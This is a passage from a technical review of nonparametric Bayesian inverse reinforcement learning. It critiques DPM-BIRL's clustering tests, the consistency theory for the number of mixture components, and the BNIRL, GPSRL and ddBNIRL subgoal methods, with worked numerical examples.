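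Katupilla and Lakshminath score the clusters with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two groupings by counting pairs. Let N be the number of pairs of demonstrations, A the number of pairs by the same expert, B the number in the same inferred cluster, and S the number that share both. A random grouping with the same cluster sizes would have AB/N shared pairs on average, so the index is

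ARI = (S − AB/N) / (½(A + B) − AB/N)

A perfect grouping scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. With ten demonstrations by each of two experts, N = 190 and A = 90. If one demonstration is in the wrong cluster, B = 91 and S = 81, and the score is 0.80.

A method with a single reward puts all the demonstrations in one cluster. Every pair then shares a cluster, so B = N and S = A, and the numerator is A − A = 0 whatever reward the method has learned. The maximum-entropy baseline in the test therefore had to score 0, as Katupilla and Lakshminath acknowledge. The EM method with two clusters would have been a more informative comparison.

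They also scaled the true and learned weights to length 1 and measured the distance between them. The average distance was 1.355 for the mixture and 1.194 for the single reward. Two such vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the mixture's weights had little in common with the true ones. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the sampler recovered the relevant weights accurately. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a grouping can be perfect even if the rewards behind it are wrong.

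The number of clusters also varied between runs. In a separate test of the settings, the sampler ran for 300 sweeps with five values of α from 1 to 10. It found three or four clusters every time, including at α = 5, although there were two experts.

### Three reward types

The second test added ten demonstrations by an expert who sought black objects and avoided green ones. Katupilla and Lakshminath report that the sampler found three clusters in every run, but the ARI was only 0.58. It would have scored almost as high, 0.55, with only two clusters if it had merged two of the experts completely and made no other mistake.

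The default grid contained no blue objects, so the expert who sought blue and avoided red was only avoiding red, and often behaved like the expert who sought black. Only one of 20 other random grids contained red, blue and black objects, and the ARI on that grid was 0.48. The sampler found three clusters there between sweeps 150 and 250 but then repeatedly merged the experts who sought blue and black, which contradicts the claim about all runs.

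Changing α did not help, and Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the experts' behaviour overlapped too much to separate. This is plausible, although they tried only two grids. If they are right, a benchmark with three reward functions may not contain three distinguishable kinds of behaviour.

### Running the sampler in parallel

The parallel version divides the demonstrations among several worker processes. Each worker runs a sweep on its share, and the program then merges the results. The table gives the time for 100 sweeps in the test with two experts.

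| Workers | Seconds | Speed-up | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

The largest speed-up was 4.79, with eight workers, but by then the clusters were close to random. The merging step is at fault because it treats two clusters as the same only if all their weights agree to within 10⁻⁶. Each worker changes the weights independently, in random steps of about 0.01, so one accepted step is enough to make the program count a single cluster as two. With 16 workers, it counted 16 to 18 clusters.

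Katupilla and Lakshminath propose having one process update all the weights and send them to the others. This would stop the weights drifting apart, but the parallel sampler would still be an approximation, because each assignment under the restaurant process depends on all the others and the workers would still be using outdated cluster sizes.

### Other recent mixtures

Many recent mixture models fix the number of rewards in advance. *MiCRo* (2025) models human preferences between pairs of answers as a mixture of K reward functions, with weights that depend on the question. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also assumes K rewards, but lets the demonstrator switch between them from step to step. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups users instead of demonstrations, alternating between reassigning users to clusters and updating a neural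 reward for each cluster.

Mone clusters demonstrations by behaviour before learning any rewards, which avoids fixing the number of clusters in advance. A neural network converts each demonstration into a vector, and an algorithm links similar vectors in a graph and looks for groups that remain stable as its settings change. Ordinary IRL then learns one reward per group. The method grouped demonstrations better than Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural method that needs the number of clusters in advance. It also works with continuous states and actions, where Mone describes nonparametric Bayesian methods as requiring too much computation. However, because it counts kinds of behaviour, two equally good routes to the same goal could form two groups even though one reward explains both.

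### The prior expects more clusters as data arrive

The expected number of clusters under the Chinese restaurant process depends only on α and the number of demonstrations, not on the number of experts. The table gives some values.

| α | 12 demonstrations | 120 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16.6 | 27.9 |

If four people each record 30 demonstrations instead of 3, the expected number of clusters under the prior rises, even though the number of people is the same. This matters because a large amount of data does not always correct the prior.

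*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) distinguishes components, the distributions that generated the data, from clusters, the groups into which the model sorts the data. It proves that if the data come from t components and α is fixed, the posterior probability of exactly t clusters does not approach 1 as the amount of data grows without limit. The theorem covers normal distributions and nearly all discrete ones. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013), all the data come from a single normal distribution, and the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0.

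### Why small extra clusters survive

According to Miller and Harrison, the growth of the prior is not the main cause. The restaurant process also favours very unequal cluster sizes. If 100 demonstrations form two clusters, the probability that one has a single member is about 20%, about 50 times the probability of an even split.

With α = 1 and n demonstrations, the prior probability of a single cluster is 1/n. The n partitions that set one demonstration apart have a total prior probability of 1/(n − 1), which is almost the same. Adding demonstrations therefore hardly changes the prior odds of the extra cluster against a single one. Setting a demonstration apart lowers the likelihood, because its reward is then drawn from the prior without information from the other demonstrations, but this loss does not necessarily grow with n.

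Suppose the shared reward explains each demonstration 64 times as well as the prior does on average. The posterior odds that one demonstration has its own cluster, rather than all of them sharing one, are then about 1 to 64 with α = 1 and 5 to 64 with α = 5, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Splits that separate more than one demonstration add to the odds against a single cluster. The error may therefore be modest in IRL, because a reward drawn at random from the prior usually fits badly.

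The theorem does not give the size of the error. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) suggests that the choice of α may matter more with limited data, which fits the results of Bighashdel and colleagues. But Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, show small extra clusters appearing in a simulation with 250 points from three normal distributions. The clusters of 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations in the robot simulator resemble these, though they could reflect real differences in driving.

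### A prior on the concentration parameter

Miller and Harrison's theorem assumes a fixed α, and they conjectured that a prior on α might not solve the problem. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in the cases it covers, a suitable prior on α makes the probability of the correct number of clusters go to 1, while no fixed α does.

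With α fixed, each additional cluster multiplies the prior part of the posterior odds by α, no matter how much data there is. If α has a prior instead, this factor shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of observations, because the posterior for α concentrates near zero. This shrinkage is slow, and going from 100 to 10,000 observations only halves the factor.

The main theorem assumes that:

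- the prior on α has a density that behaves like a power of α near zero and has a sufficiently thin tail, as a uniform prior on a bounded interval does
- the components have the same shape and differ only in their position on a line
- each component has bounded support, meaning that it can produce values only within a limited interval
- the intervals of different components do not overlap
- the model uses the correct shape

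Reward mixtures do not meet these conditions. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions, not a point on a line, and a Boltzmann demonstrator takes every available action with nonzero probability. Any two experts can therefore produce the same demonstration, so their components always overlap. Katupilla and Lakshminath list a prior on α as future work. It may well help, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

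### Finite mixtures with a prior on their size

A more direct solution is to assume a finite number of components and put a prior on that number. Miller and Harrison call this a mixture of finite mixtures. For example, the number might be one plus a Poisson variable. A parameter γ controls how equal the components' shares tend to be.

This model has its own restaurant process, in which a demonstration joins a cluster of m others with probability proportional to m + γ, rather than m as in the Dirichlet process. The weight of a new cluster depends on how many clusters already exist. With γ = 1, if 100 demonstrations form two clusters, every split of sizes is equally likely, so the probability that one cluster has a single member is 2%, compared with 20% under the Dirichlet process. Using this model in DPM-BIRL would only require changing the rule for proposing clusters.

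If the component distributions are correct and identifiable, the posterior settles on the true number of components for almost all parameter values. Sampling is slower, though, because the prior discourages small clusters, and a sampler that moves one demonstration at a time therefore has trouble starting a new one. Miller and Harrison recommend moves that split or merge whole clusters. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) discusses keeping the Dirichlet process instead, then merging similar clusters and discarding very small ones. In IRL, clusters would have to be compared by behaviour rather than by reward weights.

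### Counting rewards rather than distributions

The clusters counted in all these theorems are distributions over data. Miller and Harrison's negative result does cover a standard case in IRL. It holds when the set of possible observations is finite and the model gives each one positive probability. A finite MDP has finitely many demonstrations of a fixed length, and the Boltzmann likelihood gives them all positive probability. If α is fixed, the posterior probability that DPM-BIRL assigns to any particular number of clusters will therefore not converge to 1 as demonstrations are added.

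The positive results are harder to apply because they need a true number of clusters that can be identified from the data. In a grid without blue objects, seeking blue and avoiding red produces the same behaviour as only avoiding red. Two experts with these rewards form one component, and no prior on the number of clusters can separate them. The experts would still behave differently in a grid with blue objects.

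Short demonstrations can also leave the number of clusters ambiguous. Suppose that each demonstration is a single step from the middle of the three-cell corridor, and that half of them go left and half go right. Two people who prefer opposite ends would produce these data, but so would one person who is indifferent. Longer demonstrations can distinguish these cases if people have to make similar choices repeatedly. Miller and Harrison note that with finitely many possible observations, a mixture may be identifiable only up to some maximum number of components.

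The consistency theorems also assume that the likelihood is exactly right. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that when the component distributions are wrong, the posterior probability of any given finite number of components goes to 0 as the data grow, even with a prior on that number. Ascolani and colleagues expect that even a slight error would probably have the same effect on their own result.

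Real demonstrators are unlikely to follow the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model exactly. For example, two drivers may want the same things, but one may be more careless. DPM-BIRL uses the same η for both, so it can represent the careless driver only with a smaller-scale reward. With enough demonstrations, it would tend to put the two drivers in separate clusters, even though their preferences are the same.

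## Splitting one demonstration into subgoals

DPM-BIRL assigns a single reward function to each demonstration. This does not suit a robot that collects a parcel, delivers it and returns to its charger, because the robot's goal changes after each stop. One reward function could cover the whole trip only if the state also recorded which stops the robot had already made.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) divides a single demonstration into parts. Its method, BNIRL, groups state-action pairs into clusters and assumes that the agent was heading for one particular place, a subgoal, in all the pairs of a cluster. The Chinese restaurant process lets the number of subgoals grow with the data. Michini's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), extends the method to larger problems and tests it on real vehicles.

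### Rewards with a single unknown

A state subgoal g has the reward

R(s) = c if s = g, and 0 otherwise

where c is a positive constant. The only unknown is g, so a grid with 400 cells has just 400 possible rewards. A linear reward with six features has six continuous weights.

A feature subgoal gives the reward c in every state whose features have certain values. If the feature is the distance to the nearest door, a subgoal of 0 makes every doorway a target, and it would still make sense in another building. A state subgoal is a single location and doesn't carry over to other buildings. The features have to take discrete values, and a state must match all of them exactly. Distances to several landmarks usually identify a single cell, so a feature subgoal based on them is no more general than a state subgoal.

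BNIRL has no negative subgoals, so it cannot express that an agent avoids a place. It would model a driver's detour around a police car as travel towards one or more points along the detour. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, point out that simple subgoals can reproduce behaviour of any complexity because there can be any number of them. But a long list of points along the detour would describe the driver's route without showing that the driver was avoiding the police car.

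### The joint probability

The customers in the restaurant process are now the state-action pairs, and the tables are subgoals. The model generates each action in three steps:

1. The restaurant process, with concentration parameter α, assigns pair i to a cluster zᵢ.
2. If the cluster is new, it draws its subgoal from a prior P(g).
3. The agent chooses the action aᵢ with the Boltzmann probabilities for that subgoal's reward, with confidence η.

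(Michini and How use the two Greek letters the other way round.) With J clusters and N pairs, the joint probability is

P(a, z, g | s) = P(z|α) × Π P(gⱼ) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g of cluster zᵢ)

The first product covers the clusters and the second covers the pairs. As Šošić and colleagues note, the expression is the probability of the actions given the visited states, because the model does not predict which states the agent will visit. Michini and How instead describe it as the probability of the whole observations.

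The order of the pairs does not affect this probability. BNIRL can therefore put the first and last steps of a trip in one cluster, and it can handle an agent that ends where it began. But unlike later models, it does not use the fact that consecutive steps usually serve the same subgoal.

### Two Gibbs updates

BNIRL samples from the posterior with Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that redraws one unknown at a time from its probability given the current values of all the others. The assignment of pair i follows the rule that Katupilla and Lakshminath use for whole demonstrations:

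P(zᵢ = j | everything else) ∝ nⱼ × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ) for an existing cluster

P(zᵢ = new | everything else) ∝ α × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g′) for a new cluster

where nⱼ is the number of other pairs in cluster j, and g′ is a subgoal drawn from the prior.

Suppose an agent in the three-cell corridor makes four moves, walking from L to R and back. The sampler currently assigns the first two moves to a subgoal at R and the last two to a subgoal at L. It then redraws the assignment of the second move, a step right from M. The table shows the case where c = α = η = 1, γ = 0.9, and the sampler draws M as the new subgoal.

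| Subgoal | Weight (nⱼ or α) | Probability of moving right | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0.63 | 58% |
| L | 2 | 0.11 | 21% |
| M (new) | 1 | 0.22 | 21% |

The move fits the subgoal at R best, but L's larger cluster raises the probability of assigning the move to L. With η = 5, the sampler would choose R 99% of the time. The confidence parameter therefore strongly affects how cleanly the demonstration splits.

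The second update redraws the subgoal of each cluster:

P(gⱼ = g | everything else) ∝ P(g) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g), with the product over the pairs in cluster j

The published version of this formula has a sum where it should have a product. The update has to follow from the joint distribution, and Michini and How's joint distribution multiplies the probabilities of the actions, as does the one in Michini's thesis. The error would matter in an implementation. Suppose a cluster contains ten actions, and one candidate subgoal gives each of them a probability of 0.9 while another gives each 0.3. With equal priors, the product favours the first candidate by about 59,000 to 1. The sum favours it by only 3 to 1, however many actions the cluster contains, so the sampler would pick the wrong subgoal a quarter of the time.

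Starting a cluster is much easier in BNIRL than in DPM-BIRL, where a useful new reward may need many weights to be right at once. BNIRL chooses from a short list, so even a random draw has a fair chance of finding a suitable subgoal. Because the list is finite, an implementation could instead average the probability of the action over every candidate.

### Only places the demonstrator reached

Michini and How shorten the list of candidate subgoals further by including only states that appear in the demonstrations. This assumes that the demonstrator eventually reaches every subgoal, though not necessarily by the best route.

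The restriction excludes any goal that lies beyond the end of a recording. Šošić and colleagues illustrate this with two paths that approach the same target from different directions and stop short of it. A single subgoal at the target would explain both, but BNIRL has to use a separate one for each. In another example, an agent heads for a distant goal, is briefly distracted and then resumes its course. The distant goal could serve as the subgoal both before and after the distraction, but BNIRL can't select it, so it needs an extra subgoal for the part before.

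Adding the unvisited states would not fully solve the problem, because the Boltzmann likelihood favours nearby subgoals. Suppose an agent can either step towards its subgoal or stay where it is, with γ = 0.9 and c = η = 1. It steps with probability 0.71 when the subgoal is one step away, but only 0.53 when the subgoal is 20 steps away, because discounting makes the two choices almost equally valuable at that distance. A single step is therefore better evidence for a near subgoal than for a distant one in the same direction.

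Šošić and colleagues also found that, with a uniform prior over all states, the likelihood places too much probability on corners and cells along the walls. An agent that slips there tends to bounce back, so it would collect the reward more often. They point out that increasing c makes the demonstrator look more reliable even though the task has not changed, so a value of η is meaningful only for a particular reward size and environment.

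### Planning once per candidate

Most earlier methods have to solve a new planning problem at every iteration, but BNIRL's possible rewards are all fixed before sampling starts. BNIRL solves one planning problem for each candidate subgoal, stores the Q-values, and looks them up while sampling. The number of planning problems is at most the number of distinct states in the demonstrations, however long the sampler runs. The problems are independent, so BNIRL can solve them in parallel.

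Michini and How timed their method against three others on a 20 × 20 grid. The first, Abbeel and Ng's method, looks for a reward whose optimal policy matches the demonstrator's average features. The second, maximum margin planning, looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score better than alternatives by a margin. The third is Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL. The table gives times in seconds. The totals for 20 and 100 iterations follow from the first two columns, and the last two columns come from Michini's thesis.

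| Method | Start-up | Per iteration | Total, 20 iterations | Total, 100 iterations | Iterations to converge | Total to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 19.5 | 36.3 | 10 | 17.4 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.42 | 1.65 | 33.4 | 165.4 | 10 | 16.9 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.41 | 1.16 | 23.6 | 116.4 | 20 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 | 66.0 | 327.6 | 105 | 344 |

BNIRL and Abbeel and Ng's method had both converged by the tenth iteration, when Abbeel and Ng's was half a second ahead. BNIRL overtook it at the eleventh and was more than four times as fast after 100. Michini chose the example so that these two methods would take about the same time overall, and none of the programs was optimised, so the table mainly shows how the methods divide their work.

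The demonstrations in this test contained 75 state-action pairs, so start-up took at least 0.2 seconds per candidate. At that rate, a demonstration that visited 10,000 different states would take over half an hour to prepare, and longer on a larger grid. Michini expects BNIRL to be faster than the other methods when demonstrations are short and contain many subgoals, and slower when there is a lot of data with a single goal. Arora and Doshi identify large state spaces and long trajectories as the main computational difficulty.

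### Three tests on a grid

Michini and How ran three tests on 20 × 20 grids with walls. The agent could stay in place or move in any of eight directions, and a move went in the chosen direction 70% of the time. The demonstrators always chose optimal actions. The score was the number of demonstrated actions that differed from the learned policy's, averaged over 25 runs.

In the first test, the demonstrator visited three subgoals one after another. BNIRL reached its lowest error after about 40 iterations, and after 100 it had found the correct coordinates of all three. The subgoal assignments of some actions were still uncertain, because more than one subgoal could explain them.

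The second test used a reward that suited the other methods, a weighted sum of the distances to six landmarks, with random weights. The demonstrator followed this reward for five runs of 15 steps. Within 20 iterations, BNIRL with either state or feature subgoals reached the same low error as Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum margin planning, while Bayesian IRL took about 100. BNIRL can therefore reproduce behaviour that did not come from subgoals, at least in the states where it saw that behaviour.

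In the third test, the demonstrator left its starting cell, visited three other cells and returned to the start. BNIRL found all four subgoals, including the starting cell, while the errors of the three other methods did not converge. Those methods were bound to fail because they use a single reward that depends only on position. Under such a reward, an agent that can stay in place gains nothing by travelling in a loop, since it could stop at the most rewarding cell and collect that reward at every step. The result confirms that BNIRL can handle a kind of task that the others cannot represent, but the demonstrations were generated from BNIRL's own assumptions.

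All three scores covered only the demonstrated states, so a method could do well without predicting anything about other states. BNIRL is weak at predictions for unvisited states because it can use only cluster sizes to infer which subgoal applies there.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Michini and How prove that the combination of subgoals and assignments their sampler visits most often converges to the one with the lowest expected loss as the number of iterations goes to infinity. The loss is 0 if all the subgoals and assignments are correct and 1 otherwise, so the combination with the highest posterior probability minimises the expected loss. (The 2012 paper swaps the two loss values, and the thesis corrects this.) The sampler can reach any combination because every Gibbs update gives every option a positive probability.

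The theorem concerns convergence over the sampler's iterations, with the demonstrations held fixed. It does not show that more demonstrations would lead BNIRL to the demonstrator's real subgoals, and it assumes that the model generated the actions. If the demonstrator was avoiding something, for example, the sampler would still converge to the most probable list of places to head for.

The sampler may also need an impractical number of iterations. If 20 actions could each belong to either of two subgoals, there are about a million combinations of assignments. A run of a few hundred iterations might never visit the same combination twice, in which case the most frequent one would be uninformative. This is less of a problem for finding the subgoals, which BNIRL had identified correctly in the first grid test while some of the assignments were still changing.

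### Grids with a million states

In large problems, computing Q-values for the whole state space becomes impractical, even if it is done only once per candidate. Michini, Cutler and How (2013), in *Scalable reward learning from demonstration*, modify BNIRL so that it no longer needs the optimal value function. The thesis describes two ways to do this.

The first, real-time dynamic programming, plans only in the part of the state space near the demonstration:

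1. Start with the demonstrated states and every state that the agent can reach from them in one step.
2. Solve the planning problem on these states alone.
3. Simulate an agent that follows the result from a random demonstrated state, and add the states it passes through and their neighbours.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a simulation adds nothing new.

The amount of planning then depends mainly on the length of the demonstration. Michini tested this on grids with between 100 and 1,000,000 states. On small grids it was slower than full planning, because the simulations take time, but on grids with more than 1,000 states it was about ten times as fast. Full planning on the largest grid would have taken weeks. Spreading the candidates over 25 processor cores made BNIRL even faster.

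Abbeel and Ng's method also ran faster with the same approximation, so only the gain from the extra cores is specific to BNIRL. The error on the demonstrated actions rose slightly for both methods. Each demonstration in this test went from one random cell to another, so the test did not show whether BNIRL still splits a long demonstration correctly.

### Using a controller instead of planning

The second approach does without planning. A quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, has six state variables even in a model restricted to a vertical plane, namely two positions, an angle and their rates of change. Michini estimates that a modest grid over one square metre would have more than 10 billion states. But engineers often have a controller that can steer such a vehicle towards a given point. BNIRL can compare the demonstrated action a with the action a′ that the controller would take to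 get from s to g:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−η‖a − a′‖)

Michini's controller sets a velocity that points straight at the subgoal. Suppose the demonstrator moves east at 1 m/s and the controller chooses the same speed. A subgoal to the east then gives a distance of 0 and a factor of 1. A subgoal to the north gives a distance of 1.41 and, with η = 1, a factor of 0.24.

The scale of the distance matters, because normalising the probabilities cannot undo a change inside the exponential. Michini states that the scale does not matter, since the sampler normalises the probabilities. Switching the velocities from metres to centimetres per second, for example, has the same effect as raising η a hundredfold, so a user who changes the units has to change η as well.

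The first test used recordings of pedestrians in a busy university building. Given 1,000 state-action pairs, BNIRL took about 400 iterations to find a subgoal at each of the four places where most walkers were going. It also found a fifth subgoal, which Michini attributes to noise in the estimated velocities. The controller is too simple to account for walls or furniture, so BNIRL could also treat a turn around an obstacle as a change of goal.

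In the second test, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor around the room by hand while cameras tracked it. BNIRL reduced the path to four subgoals, one at each corner. Using these subgoals as waypoints, a quadrotor then flew a path that closely matched the demonstration. In another recording, the person moved at random between the four corners of a square, and BNIRL identified exactly those four corners as subgoals. A third recording showed a flip. BNIRL found two subgoals, one at the bottom and one at the top with the quadrotor upside down, and the real quadrotor then performed the flip.

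The sampler took about three seconds in each case, and the whole process from demonstration to flight took about ten seconds. The demonstrator could not crash the vehicle and could move it in ways that it could not fly. However, BNIRL supplied only the waypoints, which had to follow the order of the demonstration, and an existing flight controller flew the vehicle.

### Gaussian process subgoals

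Michini developed Gaussian process subgoal reward learning (GPSRL) for the many systems that have no controller able to take them to an arbitrary state. GPSRL works in continuous spaces without dividing them into a grid. The journal article *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning From Demonstration* (Michini, Walsh and colleagues, 2015) presents it together with the discrete version.

In a continuous space, an agent almost never hits an exact point, so a reward at one point would have no effect. GPSRL replaces the point with a Gaussian process trained on a single value, the reward r at the subgoal g. With a squared exponential kernel and no noise, the mean is a smooth bump:

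R(s) = r exp(−|s − g|² / 2ℓ²)

The Gaussian process has a much smaller role in GPSRL than in GPIRL, which learns the rewards at many inducing points. GPSRL fixes the height of each bump in advance and takes its centre from the demonstrated states, skipping any very close to an existing candidate. More data can produce more bumps, but each keeps the same simple shape.

GPSRL also uses Gaussian processes for planning. Given a model of how the system responds to each action, it fits them to the optimal values at the demonstrated states and uses them to predict Q-values everywhere else. Like BNIRL, it plans once for each candidate subgoal.

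Because there are infinitely many actions, GPSRL also changes the likelihood. It divides by the largest term instead of the sum:

exp(ηQ⋆(s, a)) / max exp(ηQ⋆(s, b)), with the maximum taken over actions b

This ratio is 1 for the best action and lower for all others, but it is not a proper probability. If all ten possible actions are equally good for a subgoal, the usual Boltzmann formula gives each action 0.1, while this ratio gives each 1. A subgoal that explains nothing about the agent's choice can therefore score higher than one for which the demonstrated action was nearly the best. The risk is greatest for distant subgoals, where discounting leaves little difference between actions.

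### Learning manoeuvres from a radio-controlled car

Michini tested GPSRL on a radio-controlled car. The state was the car's forward and sideways velocity, turn rate and wheel speed, and the actions were the steering angle and commanded wheel speed. A subgoal in this space is a way of moving, such as a steady left turn, rather than a place in the room, so it can be used anywhere on the floor.

A person drove the car for 30 seconds, going straight, turning normally and drifting (turning with the tyres sliding). With η = 25 and α = 0.001, GPSRL found six subgoals within about 200 iterations. Michini labelled them stopping, driving straight, turning left, turning right, drifting left and drifting right. The assignments formed continuous stretches of driving, although the prior does not favour this.

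At 100 measurements per second, the recording has about 3,000 state-action pairs. The expected number of clusters under the prior is only 1.01, so the six subgoals must have come mainly from the likelihood. When ten more recordings of the same kinds of driving were added, the number of subgoals did not grow steadily but stayed within two standard deviations of six, averaged over 25 trials. This is reassuring because Dirichlet process mixtures can keep adding small clusters as data arrive, although two standard deviations is a wide margin.

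Michini then converted the subgoals into options, a standard way to represent skills in reinforcement learning. An option consists of a set of starting states, a policy, and a rule for when to stop. The car drove three of the six manoeuvres by itself, and its paths closely matched the demonstrated ones. Michini compared the paths only in plots, without measuring the error or running another learning method on the same recordings.

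The number of subgoals GPSRL found depended heavily on η, the assumed confidence in the driver. In a separate test, the driver deliberately made right turns of three different sizes. Over 50 trials for each value of η, GPSRL found one subgoal when η was below 10, about three when η was between 10 and 60, and more when η was above 60, because it treated small errors as intentional.

Michini suggests that the same procedure could measure skill. If the driver was trying to make the same turn every time, the value of η at which a second subgoal appears would indicate how consistent the driving was. This requires knowing how many manoeuvres the driver intended. The same recording could come from a precise driver with three aims or a careless driver with one, and which explanation GPSRL returns depends on the η the user sets.

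## Subgoals that depend on place, time and constraints

BNIRL treats the steps of a demonstration as interchangeable, so its prior gives a step the same probability of being grouped with one from an hour earlier as with the one just before it. One mistaken step during a steady walk can therefore be assigned to the cluster for a different part of the walk.

The same assumption limits prediction. Suppose BNIRL has assigned 60 steps to a subgoal in the east of a building and 40 to one in the west. In a room the demonstrator never entered, BNIRL gives the eastern subgoal a probability of about 60%, even if the demonstrator headed west from every neighbouring room.

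Šošić and colleagues replace this prior with one that depends on distance. Their method, distance-dependent BNIRL (ddBNIRL), has a spatial version, in which the subgoal depends on where the agent is, and a temporal version, in which it depends on when the agent acts.

### Clusters built from links

In the ordinary Chinese restaurant process, each customer chooses a table. In the distance-dependent version, which Blei and Frazier introduced in 2011, each customer chooses another customer to sit with, or chooses nobody. Everyone connected by a chain of these choices shares a table. The probabilities are

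P(i links to j) ∝ f(distance from i to j), for another customer j

P(i links to itself) ∝ ν

where the score f falls with distance, and a larger ν produces more tables.

Suppose the customers are the three cells of the corridor, f is 1/2 at distance 1 and 1/4 at distance 2, and ν is 1/4. The table compares the resulting groups with those of the ordinary process with α = 1.

| Groups | Ordinary process | Distance-dependent process |
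|---|---|---|
| L, M and R together | 33% | 75% |
| L and M together, R alone | 17% | 10% |
| M and R together, L alone | 17% | 10% |
| L and R together, M alone | 17% | 4% |
| All separate | 17% | 1% |

The ordinary process gives the same probability to all three ways of pairing two cells, but the distance-dependent process makes pairing the two outer cells less than half as likely as pairing either of them with the middle cell.

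In the spatial version of ddBNIRL, the customers are all the states of the environment, including those the demonstrator never visited. In the temporal version, the customers are the demonstrated steps, and the distance between two steps is the time between them.

Straight-line distance could work poorly in the spatial version, because two cells on either side of a wall may be a long walk apart. Šošić and colleagues instead use the average number of steps the agent would need to get from one state to the other. If the corridor door were closed, M and R would be infinitely far apart. This distance also works for states that are not places.

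A prior that favours grouping nearby states makes it harder to recognise a single goal that the agent approaches from two sides. Adding a small constant to f solves this because distant states then still have some chance of sharing a cluster.

### A likelihood that ignores distance and scale

ddBNIRL also removes the Boltzmann likelihood's bias towards nearby subgoals. It first rescales the Q-values in each state:

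Q•(s, a) = (Q⋆(s, a) − lowest Q⋆ in s) / (highest Q⋆ in s − lowest Q⋆ in s)

P(a|s, g) ∝ exp(ηQ•(s, a))

The best action now always scores 1 and the worst 0. If an agent can either step towards its subgoal or stay put, it steps with probability 0.73 when η = 1, whether the subgoal is one step away or 20. BNIRL's formula gave 0.71 at one step and 0.53 at 20. Scaling the reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change these probabilities, so a value of η means the same thing in every environment.

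The rescaling magnifies trivial differences. When every action leads to nearly the same outcome, the best still scores 1 and the worst 0, so the method treats an almost arbitrary choice as deliberate.

### Sampling the links and predicting actions

The sampler redraws one link at a time. If a new link would merge two clusters, the sampler multiplies its prior weight by

(likelihood of the merged cluster) / (product of the likelihoods of the two separate clusters)

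Each likelihood is an average over all the candidate subgoals. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, and each cluster's actions fit one candidate well and the rest hardly at all. The ratio is about 100 if both clusters fit the same candidate, because the merged likelihood includes that candidate's prior probability of 1/100 once, while the product of the separate likelihoods includes it twice. The ratio is close to zero if the clusters fit different candidates.

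Removing a link can split a cluster, so one update can move a whole block of states, whereas BNIRL moves one step at a time. To predict an action in a given state, ddBNIRL then does the following:

1. Take one sample of the links and find the cluster that contains the state.
2. Compute the probability of each candidate subgoal from the actions demonstrated in that cluster.
3. Average the action probabilities over the candidates.
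4. Repeat for the other samples, average the results and choose the most probable action.

In the spatial version, every state belongs to a cluster, so this procedure also covers unvisited states. The temporal version produces a separate policy for each phase of the demonstration, and the user has to know which phase the agent is in.

ddBNIRL still solves one planning problem per candidate, as BNIRL does. The work in each sweep of the sampler is then at worst proportional to the number of candidates times the numbers of steps, clusters and links. With 400 states, all of them candidates, 100 steps and five clusters, that is 80 million operations for the spatial version and 20 million for the temporal one, which has a link for each step instead of each state.

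### A path that crosses itself

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move in four directions. It moves east through cell X, loops round to the north and later moves south through X. The table gives the probability of its two moves at X under three explanations, using the rescaled likelihood with η = 5.

| Explanation | East on first pass | South on second pass | Both moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subgoal, due east of X | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
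| One subgoal, south-east of X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Subgoal due east, then one due south | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The temporal version can give the agent a different subgoal on each pass through X, because the passes happen at different times. The spatial version has to give X a single subgoal, so it can either treat the second move as a mistake or choose a subgoal to the south-east that the agent was never heading for. With the south-east subgoal, it predicts east or south with equal probability on both passes, while the temporal version predicts east on the first and south on the second. The two versions can still agree about the cells further west and north of X, which the agent crossed only once.

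If the agent's goal never changed and the move south was a slip, the spatial version gives the better explanation. Šošić and colleagues argue that the spatial version is sufficient when a rational agent's choices depend only on the recorded state. A designer can sometimes meet this condition by adding information to the state. If the state includes whether the agent has reached its first goal, then X before and X after reaching it are different states, each with its own subgoal.

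### Tests on random environments and a robot arm

Šošić and colleagues first tested both versions of ddBNIRL on Michini and How's grid with three subgoals. Both divided the path into smoother segments than BNIRL did. The posterior for one subgoal also showed uncertainty that a single best guess would have hidden. It covered a wide area behind a wall, because an agent heading for any cell there would have taken the same detour.

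The main comparison used randomly generated environments with 100 states and 10 actions, in which an action usually led to one of only a few states. The demonstrator chose the optimal action 90% of the time, and each path had 10 steps. The score was the value lost by following the learned policy, relative to the value of the optimal policy. The baselines were BNIRL, an extended version of BNIRL, maximum-entropy IRL, Abbeel and Ng's method, and a method that clusters states without inferring goals.

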